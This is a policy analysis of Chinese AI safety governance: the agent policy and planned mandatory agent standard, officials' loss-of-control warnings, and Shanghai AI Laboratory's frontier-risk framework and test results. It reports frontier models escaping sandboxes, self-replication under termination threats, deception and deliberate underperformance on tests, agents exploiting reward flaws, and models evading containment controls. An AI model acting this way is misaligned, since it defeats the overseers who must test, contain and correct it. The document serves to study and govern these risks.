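The current rules also make such a case unlikely to appear under that name. If a chatbot helped someone make a weapon, regulators could treat the answer as illegal content or punish the provider for failing to stop and report the user. If a developer's unreleased model copied itself to another computer without permission, the Interim Measures would not apply. Regulators might be able to use general cybersecurity or criminal law if the copy broke into someone else's system, but only after the damage was done.

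## Will the planned agent standard make loss-of-control safeguards compulsory?

The planned standard will probably make only some loss-of-control safeguards compulsory, and only for agents that companies offer to the public. China's standards authorities approved work on this mandatory standard for agent safety in June 2026. Limits on permissions and ways to interrupt an agent would fit its announced scope. There is little reason in that scope to expect pre-release tests of whether a model can deceive its developer, copy itself or escape oversight. A May 2026 policy on agents addresses some of the same issues, but it does not bind companies on its own.

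### The May 2026 policy

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planner) and the industry ministry, MIIT, jointly issued a policy on the use and development of agents. Its Chinese title uses *shishi yijian* (实施意见), or "implementation opinions", which is a policy document and not a regulation. Chinese lawyers writing on Mondaq also classify it as a policy document, although they shorten its name to "the new rules". English news reports differ in how binding they make it sound. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) uses "implementation guidelines", while the Reuters report in The Standard refers to "rules".

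Much of the policy promotes the industry. 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that the policy lists 19 uses for agents, from manufacturing to government services. The policy also supports a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. On safety, the three agencies want clear product rules, stronger control of agents' behaviour and a grading system that leaves agents room to develop while keeping them well managed.

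The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The other risks on the list suggest that the term has the weaker sense of *shikong*, in which an agent malfunctions or an attacker hijacks it while it is working. The term would also cover an agent that resists being switched off, but Reuters' account does not link the term to AI competing with humans for power.

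The best-known passage concerns the abilities to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Suppose an office agent with access to email and shared files starts deleting folders nobody asked it to touch. Monitoring software detects the deletions, someone intervenes by pausing the task, the system blocks further damage by withdrawing the agent's access, and staff recover the folders from a backup. This sequence works well for reversible mistakes, but less well if the agent has already emailed the files to a stranger or started a copy of itself on another machine.

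### Does the policy command or encourage?

Reuters reports that the policy requires developers to improve these four abilities, but the Chinese text is weaker. In the translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the abilities appear in a paragraph on improving "agent toolchains", in a chapter on foundations for development. The agencies call for developing security tools, such as software that detects abnormal behaviour, to improve the ability to deal with "non-compliant" agents.

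The sentence has no grammatical subject, which is common in Chinese policy documents, so it could be addressed to research institutes and security companies as much as to agent developers. It sets no deadline or test, and an agent developer that ignored it would be hard to punish for doing so.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the agencies use even softer verbs. They "encourage" companies to follow the relevant standards and "support" mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. The firmest language is in the opening principles, which treat the safety, reliability and trustworthiness of agents as "bottom-line requirements". These principles set out what future rules should protect, without specifying what companies must do.

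Under the policy, users should also know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say over them. This protects a user whose agent is about to make a bad purchase, but it does not protect other people from a user who approves a cyberattack. It also gives no role to an outsider who might want to stop a dangerous agent.

### The project notice

The planned standard has a firmer legal basis. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) approved plans for it and 28 other mandatory standards in a notice dated 27 June 2026.

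| Item | Detail |
|---|---|
| Chinese title | 智能体应用安全基本要求 |
| Official English title | *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application* |
| Plan number | 20263116-Q-252 |
| Authority in charge | CAC |
| Committee entrusted with the work | TC260 |
| Drafting bodies | China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre |
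| Time allowed | 18 months |

The longest period in the notice is eighteen months, which would end in late December 2027. Companies normally get some time to adapt after publication, so the duties may not apply until 2028. No draft for public comment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 that must have an English edition under the notice, which suggests the authorities want foreign companies or governments to read it.

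The industry newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (人民邮电报) gave the fullest public description of the standard's scope in a July 2026 article that Xinhua republished. The standard will cover agent products and services for the public. The newspaper says the danger has spread from what AI outputs to what it does on its own, and names four problems: leaked information, permissions that get out of control, misused tools, and agents that depart from the user's intent. The drafters also want to turn broad safety principles into technical requirements that testers can check.

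The article praises China Mobile at length, so it is better evidence of what the drafters intend than of how good the standard will be. But it describes a standard that goes well beyond content security. An agent could meet every content rule and still fail the standard by using an administrator's password without permission.

### Deployed agents or dangerous models?

The table compares possible safeguards with this announced scope. The ratings are inferences, since the requirements themselves are not public.

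| Safeguard | Fit with the announced scope |
|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and tools | Strong; both are among the named problems |
| Logs of an agent's actions | Good; testers would need them to check other requirements |
| Interruption and recovery | Good; the May policy calls for both abilities |
| Tests for departures from the user's intention | Good; this is also a named problem |
| Tests for self-replication | Weak, though a limited version is possible |
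| Tests for deception of evaluators | Weak |
| Controls on models in internal use | None; these are not services for the public |

The official title also suggests this, since it refers to the "application" of agents and not to the models that run them. The three drafting bodies are a telecoms operator, a standards institute and an emergency response centre. They know a great deal about networks and incidents, but none is a leading Chinese model developer. They could still invite one to join.

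The demand for testable requirements may also push the drafters towards ordinary controls. Testers can easily check whether an agent can open a forbidden database, but it is much harder to check whether it hides its abilities when it recognises a test. A warning about deception and self-replication has already been dropped once, when TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI became a national standard.

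There is a reasonable case for expecting more from the standard. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions among the flaws of existing models, and includes an appendix on managing agents. CNCERT, one of the three drafters, organised version 2.0 of the framework. The people involved therefore know about these risks, and the phrase "departing from the user's intention" is broad enough to include an agent that conceals what it has done.

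The standard could cover self-replication in a limited form. A legal article on Mondaq lists "rogue" agents among ten security risks for companies, giving the example of a hijacked agent that copies itself through a configuration interface and keeps consuming computing resources. The standard could prohibit a public agent from starting new copies of itself without approval, and a tester could check this in an afternoon. The test would cover copies of the agent program inside the provider's system, but it would not show whether the underlying model could copy its own parameters out without authorization and run elsewhere.

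China Mobile, one of the standard's drafters, is already working on how to measure agent security. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by China Mobile staff, sets out 55 metrics in four groups, with methods that include simulated attacks and tests on running agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. It has no official status in China, but China Mobile could bring some of the same metrics to the mandatory standard.

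TC260 is also preparing voluntary guidance that could feed into the planned standard. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* gives the comment period for a guide on agent interaction as 29 July to 12 August 2026. This guide too is about agents in use, since it covers how they deal with one another and with external tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

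As with today's compulsory assessments, the largest gap would be the period before launch, because the standard would apply only to public products. It would probably not cover publishing a model's parameters either, unless the developer also offered an agent built on the model. A company that downloaded the model and turned it into a public agent would have to comply.

### What mandatory status would change

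The Standardization Law bans products and services that fail a mandatory standard, so the agent standard would bind the company that offers the service, whether it trained the model or bought access to it. The standard would apply even to services that cannot influence public opinion, which today's compulsory security assessment does not cover. Falling short of the requirements would be unlawful, so a company could no longer treat them as a benchmark to discuss with a regulator during filing.

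It is less certain who would check compliance. The law gives supervision of standards to the standards authorities and the ministries responsible for each field, so the CAC is the most likely regulator for online agents. People's Posts expects the standard to provide a legal basis for industry supervision, market access and technical testing. "Market access" suggests a check before launch, but a standard normally sets only technical requirements, and other rules set the procedure. Officials would still have to decide whether companies test their own agents, hire a laboratory or apply for approval.

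Any fines would also come from other laws, because the Standardization Law refers regulators to statutes such as the Product Quality Law and the law on consumer rights for administrative penalties. The Product Quality Law was written for manufactured goods and ties some fines to the value of the goods, which is awkward for an agent that a company offers for free. The Cybersecurity Law may fit better, since it requires network products and services to meet the mandatory parts of national standards.

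Responsibility will be hard to assign even with a clear standard. Zhao Jingwu notes in his Legal Daily commentary that the provider may not be the only party at fault. The user may have granted too many permissions or deliberately broken the provider's restrictions, and a third party may have planted malicious instructions on a web page that the agent read. He would extend security duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, according to how much control each has in practice. He also wants agents' behaviour logged and audited so that courts can establish what happened. A product standard can require those logs, but it is poorly suited to regulating users.

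In the meantime, existing law still applies to agents. The Guangzhou Internet Court recently ordered the developer of an open-source agent to stop distributing it, according to Mondaq's lawyers. The agent allegedly used low-level system permissions to read and control another company's app and get around its protections. The court held that an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the app, and did not accept that open-source publication automatically excused the developer. That reasoning could affect other freely distributed agents. But the order was an interim measure in an unfair-competition case that depended on a company having a commercial reason to sue, and nobody had been required to test the agent before its release.

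### Is it the first of its kind?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, and People's Posts makes the same claim. They are probably right in a narrow sense, since Mondaq's lawyers find that most countries have no law specifically for agents and rely on policy documents, guidance and risk frameworks. The lawyers consider Singapore's framework of January 2026 one of the more systematic. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, human approval of high-risk or irreversible actions, and testing before deployment, but it is a voluntary model for companies.

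The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already impose duties on developers of the most capable models, whether or not they sell agents. The claim would therefore be wrong if it referred to the first binding rules on loss of control.

| | China's planned standard | EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | California's SB 53 |
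|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In drafting | Duties apply since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Who must comply | Providers of agents for the public | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones |
| Main duty | Technical requirements, not yet public | Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk |
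| Loss of control | Probably through permissions and interruption | The Act's recitals mention control problems and self-replicating models | The law covers models that evade their developer's or user's control |
| Internal use before release | Not in the announced scope | Risks from development count | Large developers must address it in their frameworks |

California's law leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer, so a company with a weak framework can comply with it. The European law requires evaluation more directly, but it mentions self-replication only in its recitals, which explain the law without creating duties. A technical standard could be more specific than either law about what an agent may do with a password or how quickly a person must be able to stop it. The Chinese standard could also apply to small companies whose models fall far below the European and Californian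 thresholds.

However, existing foreign laws come closer than the announced scope of the Chinese standard to covering a model that deceives its developer during internal work. Tse's claim is therefore accurate as a description of a new type of instrument, but it is little evidence of how far China has regulated the more serious dangers.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

Separately, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under MIIT, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to help it comply (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

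The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The targets include invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

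According to Chen, it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard behind the CAC's filing system. This could be a coincidence, but the centre more likely plans to automate tests for the same risks, which are mostly about content. None of the six dimensions is specifically about weapons, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. Jailbreak tests would show how easily someone can get past a model's refusals, but not how dangerous the answers are.

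The benchmark was last known to be calling for participants, and Chen reports no duty to use it. It could become binding in practice if MIIT or another regulator asked for the scores before approving a product or buying a service. MIIT is also planning standards for its own sector. In October 2026 DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reported that the ministry had consulted on projects covering AI safety governance, agent interfaces, and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Chinese industry standards are voluntary under the Standardization Law, so these too would be compulsory only if another rule required them.

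### Filing for agents and a broader AI law

The CAC may have a compulsory procedure for agents before China has an AI law. Zhao reports that the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission recently issued a five-year plan for China's digital development that calls for better assessment and filing of agents. The plan also covers services that imitate human interaction and large models that run on users' devices, and it calls for risk assessments of AI applications in important fields.

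This could solve the procedural problem with the mandatory standard, because the standard would specify what an agent has to do and filing would give regulators an opportunity to ask for proof. The plan is still an instruction to officials, who would have to amend the existing filing rules or write new ones. If they copied the current rules, internal models would again be exempt.

Smartphones may be an early case. People's Daily Online reported in November 2026 that agents preinstalled on phones would have to be "certified for the job" (持证上岗). Regulators can check these agents before sale far more easily than agents that users download themselves, because phone makers control what they install at the factory. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported that the market regulator, which plans to make its identity-code standards mandatory, is also speeding up standards on auditing agents and on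 transactions between them.

A general AI law could go further than any of these measures, because the legislature could place duties directly on developers, including duties that apply before release. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer reference to legislation for the healthy development of AI. Its 2026 plan calls for faster progress on that legislation, along with rules on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on the May policy.

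Progress still seems to be at an early stage. According to The Straits Times, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. No official draft of a comprehensive law seems to have appeared by early December. The wording of the 2026 plan also allows several narrower laws instead of a single one, and a law on data or computing power could pass without requiring tests of what a model can do.

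## Do Chinese officials and developers act on these risks without a legal duty?

Chinese officials and developers do act on these risks to some extent without a legal duty. President Xi Jinping and senior regulators have publicly warned that people could lose control of AI, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested recent Chinese and American models for abilities such as cyberattack and self-replication. It is much less clear whether officials would hold back a Chinese model because of a bad test result, or which dangerous abilities developers test for in their own models.

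### What officials have said

In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" to be constantly refined.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already promised human control in almost the same words in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" is more recent. In DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies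 in general.

Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, using the same Chinese words (内生和衍生) that TC260 uses for its inherent and derivative classes. Framework 2.0 already had both classes in 2025, so Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed from it. Two months after the speech, TC260 included the same four measures, from laws to emergency response, in its rewritten principle on loss of control. Xi's wording therefore probably influenced version 3.0, although a Chinese committee has good reason to echo the president whether or not its drafters agree with him.

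On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC gave a more specific warning. According to Global Times, she said that some frontier models had got past sandboxes and security boundaries during safety tests and gained unauthorised access to external production systems. She cited recent incidents at several technology giants as evidence that advanced models could get out of control. She also said that the risks of AI were shifting from harmful content to autonomous action, although the CAC's compulsory tests still mostly cover content.

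Wang was less direct about weapons. She said AI had lowered the barriers to entry in biology and genetics, but the danger she described was more violations of research ethics. She did not mention in that remark that TC260 has listed help with biological weapons as a risk since 2024.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the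 state-run China Daily was harsher, calling the appeals from Amodei and other American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

Guo was milder the next day, when reporters asked about AI experts' warnings of danger to humanity. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and pointed to Framework 3.0, released the day before.

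The two replies are compatible. Guo objected to a plan that would slow everyone down while keeping China behind, but he accepted that AI could get out of control. His objection is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally. But neither reply endorsed slowing down, and since early 2026 the government has been pushing companies to use AI in every industry.

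### Real concern, or diplomacy and control?

Some observers take the warnings as a sign of real concern. MIRI, an American research group that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, cites statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that China wants to cooperate (*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore.

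The memo is weaker evidence than it looks, because MIRI chose the statements to make a case and the Chinese officials it quotes were all addressing foreign governments or international audiences. A government that only wanted to appear responsible would say much the same to them. MIRI also quotes scientists such as Andrew Yao, who has warned of "existential risks" from models that deceive people. Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute, so officials may hear his concerns, but he does not decide policy.

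Officials' domestic statements are better evidence. Xi made his January remarks to the Politburo, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the DigiChina forum that he also gave AI safety more attention at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, and write that its technical detail may show Beijing "giving real weight" to safety rhetoric that had been mostly symbolic.

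Lu suggests that the timing reflects the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind American ones, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, the danger is more immediate for China. But she also points out that a country seeking global leadership in AI has to engage with concerns that other countries share. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

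Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, puts more weight on diplomacy, writing that Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its own vision of global governance. Xi's speech supports this reading. Immediately after promising human control, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes and celebrated the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

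In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She concludes that Xi is not yet ready to give up that chance, despite the safety concerns. Sheehan and Singer also judge that development still outweighs risk in practice.

State control is another possible motive. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears, among other things, that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". Arcesati points out that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She doubts that Xi's speech or other policy signals show concern about alignment. She thinks an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggests a broader idea of human control that includes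 preserving people's judgement and power.

These motives can coexist. A party that wants to control everything important has reason to fear a system nobody can switch off, and a diplomat can believe a danger is real and still use it to China's advantage. The motives conflict when making AI safer means giving up something else China wants. For instance, withholding a powerful open-weight model would reduce the risk of misuse but also weaken China's influence abroad.

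### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

Decisions that require China to give something up would be more informative than further speeches, which will not settle the matter because they would be expected under either reading. The table lists some of these decisions, with the closest evidence so far.

| What would indicate real concern | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Regulators delay a leading Chinese model because it fails a severe-risk test | Companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its generative AI rules |
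| Developers have to test for dangerous abilities before release | Schaefer expects more pre-release testing; the mandatory agent standard is still in drafting |
| The government speeds up technical research on safety | State-backed institutes run tests for severe risks |
| Chinese institutes publish bad results about Chinese models | The Shanghai laboratory includes Chinese models in its published tests |
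| Officials treat a credible foreign test as a reason to fix a Chinese model | Wang has accused some countries of using misleading test reports to discredit others' models |

The 2023 delay in product launches is the best evidence that Beijing will accept a commercial cost. Channel NewsAsia describes it as officials holding back products until governance had caught up. But the rules that companies were waiting for mainly cover content, so although the delay shows that the CAC can slow a launch, it doesn't show that the CAC would do so over weapons or loss of control.

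Limits on foreign access to Chinese open-weight models would be harder to interpret. Arcesati mentions media reports that such restrictions may be coming, but cannot tell whether the reason is alignment or the leakage of Chinese know-how. Safety would be the likelier motive if regulators let anyone download a model once it had passed a dangerous-capability test, but they would probably be protecting technology if they blocked foreigners from an untested model that any Chinese company could download.

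The concern among Chinese experts seems real, and it has reached the leadership. There is much less evidence that leaders would put safety ahead of development when the two conflict.

### Industry pledges

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. China's AI Industry Alliance issued its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, three months after Framework 1.0, and another industry pledge followed in July 2025. It is unclear how far the signatories have carried out their promises, or whether anyone checks.

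A company can keep a general promise to test its models without testing for any severe risk, and TC260's testing advice has the same weakness. The promise would be checkable only if the company named the abilities it tests for, published the results and showed that it ran the tests before release.

### The Shanghai framework and its red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in 2025 with a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of the most capable models. They have since published version 2.0. The framework is separate from TC260's and is also voluntary.

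In the companion document *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain how it works. A developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses and evaluates the model against them, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility inside the company. The thresholds are red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators at which the developer should strengthen its safety and security measures. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

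Under the Shanghai framework, a developer sets red lines in advance for what it will not accept, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. However, nobody can penalise a developer that ignores its own red lines. TC260's framework has no comparable red lines.

To judge how close a model is to a line, the 2025 version uses three factors:

- The deployment environment, which includes where the model runs and who can oversee it.
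- The threat source, such as a criminal group or the model itself.
- The enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible.

The Shanghai factors suit severe risks better than TC260's grading scheme does, because TC260's scheme has no separate criterion for who might want to cause harm. For example, a model that is good at finding mistakes in virus experiments is less worrying in a monitored service for vetted hospitals than as a free download that a terrorist group could use.

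### Adapting the lines to open-weight models

Tse and colleagues wrote their companion document in November 2026 for Concordia AI and Z.AI, one of China's leading developers of open-weight models. They start from the practical problem that many measures in the Shanghai framework assume the developer still controls access to the model.

They propose a larger margin of safety for open-weight models, in which the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse. Developers of these models should therefore act at a lower level of ability. They also add societal resilience as a fourth factor. A country that can detect an outbreak quickly and treat its victims, for instance, would presumably suffer less from a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

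They also describe how a company can accidentally weaken an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further on ordinary, harmless data. A model that refused weapons questions when its developer tested it may therefore answer them after a hospital or bank has adapted it.

Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That is plausible today, but these requirements offer little protection against a rich criminal group, and smaller models tend to catch up with the abilities of older large ones.

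Their most debatable choice is to leave loss of control out of the list of risks that open release makes worse. They see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. But the mechanism is fairly clear, since an agent built on an open-weight model can copy itself without first stealing the parameters, as in the Fudan experiments. Nobody has documented an open-weight model escaping into the wider internet on its own, but waiting for substantial evidence is risky when the harm may be irreversible.

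Z.AI's part in the work matters because the company has a commercial interest in open release. It can also point to real benefits. Channel NewsAsia reports that Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Z.AI still put its name to a document which says that open releases are irreversible and that malicious users can remove the safeguards.

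### What the Shanghai laboratory tested

Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied its framework to existing models. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas and sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. No model crossed a red line. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the areas in a report with the same title.

| Area | Result in July 2025 | What the February 2026 update added |
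|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | No model crossed the red line | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No model crossed the red line | Tests of newer models persuading other models |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow | Tests of how bad training data spreads dishonesty |
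| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that build up their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow | Copying with limited resources and under threat of termination |
| Collusion between agents | No model crossed the red line | No new tests |

The update covers 13 models that were available by the end of January 2026. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and Tencent. The other five come from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A Chinese state-backed institute therefore tested its own country's leading models for dangerous behaviour, and its results can be used to compare countries.

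**Cyberattack.** The laboratory tested how much a model could help a human attacker and whether it could attack alone. For the first test, it used "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. For the second, it expanded a set of simulated targets to 32 environments, in which an agent has to find a weakness and then exploit it.

In the capture-the-flag exercises, models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They typically succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. These results were soon out of date, as OpenAI's agents had carried out a long attack on a real company within six months of the update.

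**Deception.** The laboratory tests whether models make false statements under pressure and whether they deliberately perform badly to hide an ability. The update adds an experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a small amount of bad data becomes dishonest about unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues found that contamination of only 1% to 5% was enough to cause this.

That figure suggests that the pass mark in China's compulsory content checks may be too loose to prevent deception, even if it is reasonable for content. Under the national standard, a manual sample of training data can pass with up to 4% unacceptable items. The comparison is rough, because the standard mostly counts illegal or harmful content, while the experiment used data chosen to mislead the model.

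**Self-replication.** To succeed, a model has to put a complete, working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The new scenario adds scarce resources and repeated threats of termination. This is closer to the situation that worries people than the first Fudan experiment, in which researchers told the models to copy themselves. The 2025 results were less alarming than Fudan's, with most models in the green zone. Different tasks and scoring methods could explain much of the difference, so neither result gives a general rate at which Chinese models can replicate.

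**Biological and chemical risks.** In one of the laboratory's tests, models look for errors in the written procedure for a biological experiment. Others measure what models know about dangerous biology and chemistry, how well they reason about it, and whether they refuse inappropriate requests. The troubleshooting test is probably the most informative, because practical mistakes are a large part of what stops an untrained person from making a weapon. The tests can identify models that deserve a closer look, but as the laboratory describes them, none measures uplift, which is how much a model would help a terrorist.

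The update's biggest weakness for this section is that it includes no new weapons tests. Liu and colleagues write that models have become much better at reasoning and coding since the previous report. An assessment from July 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much a model released in 2026 could help someone trying to make a pathogen.

The update also reports mixed results for remedies. A new training method reduced how far models shifted their opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, without harming their general abilities. But Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection for agents that write their own tools and learn from past tasks, and that these agents still reused unsafe tools and exploited flaws in how a task rewarded them. A developer that relied on a written instruction such as "do not use unsafe tools" would therefore be taking a considerable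 risk.

In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented another framework for evaluating frontier risks, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

### What the companies disclose

The Shanghai tests, run by an outside laboratory, do not show what the companies knew about their models' risks before release, or whether any company delayed a product because of what it knew. Companies are better placed to test for these risks. They can test a model during training, or a version that has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests. An outside laboratory usually gets the finished model, at the same time as everyone else.

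The document from Concordia AI and Z.AI is a step towards disclosure, because outsiders can now judge Z.AI against a method it has endorsed. But the document advises developers and does not report on Z.AI's models. A natural next step would be to publish, with each new GLM model, the yellow lines Z.AI tested for and how close the model came to them.

Other companies have been less forthcoming. British government researchers and other outside testers have found that Chinese models, like American ones, can get around the controls meant to contain them. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about such a finding on its Kimi K3. Moonshot may have run its own tests, but a user who downloads the model cannot tell whether the company already knew about the problem.

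Without a legal duty, disclosure also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because reporting a dangerous result makes it look worse than a rival that never ran the test. This is one of the better arguments for requiring companies to at least report their results, even while the science is too immature to set pass marks.

### Does any of this work follow from TC260's framework?

Little of the laboratory's testing seems to be a response to Chinese guidance. Liu and colleagues give four reasons for updating their tests: more capable models, the spread of autonomous agents, better methods of assessing risk and the growing use of open models. Guidance from TC260 is not one of the four. They rely on the American group METR for evidence of how fast agents are improving, and their introduction cites safety work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The laboratory seems to see itself more as part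 of an international research field than as a body carrying out Chinese guidance.

Tse and colleagues cite TC260 when they argue for closer cooperation between open-source developers and their communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. They also cite a United Nations scientific panel and other international reports. The citation shows that TC260's advice is useful to people who already want to do this work, but not that the advice led them to start.

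The influence may be stronger in the other direction. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, co-wrote the 2026 update and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI has joined. The people who have written red lines and run self-replication tests in Shanghai are therefore well placed to propose them as national standards.
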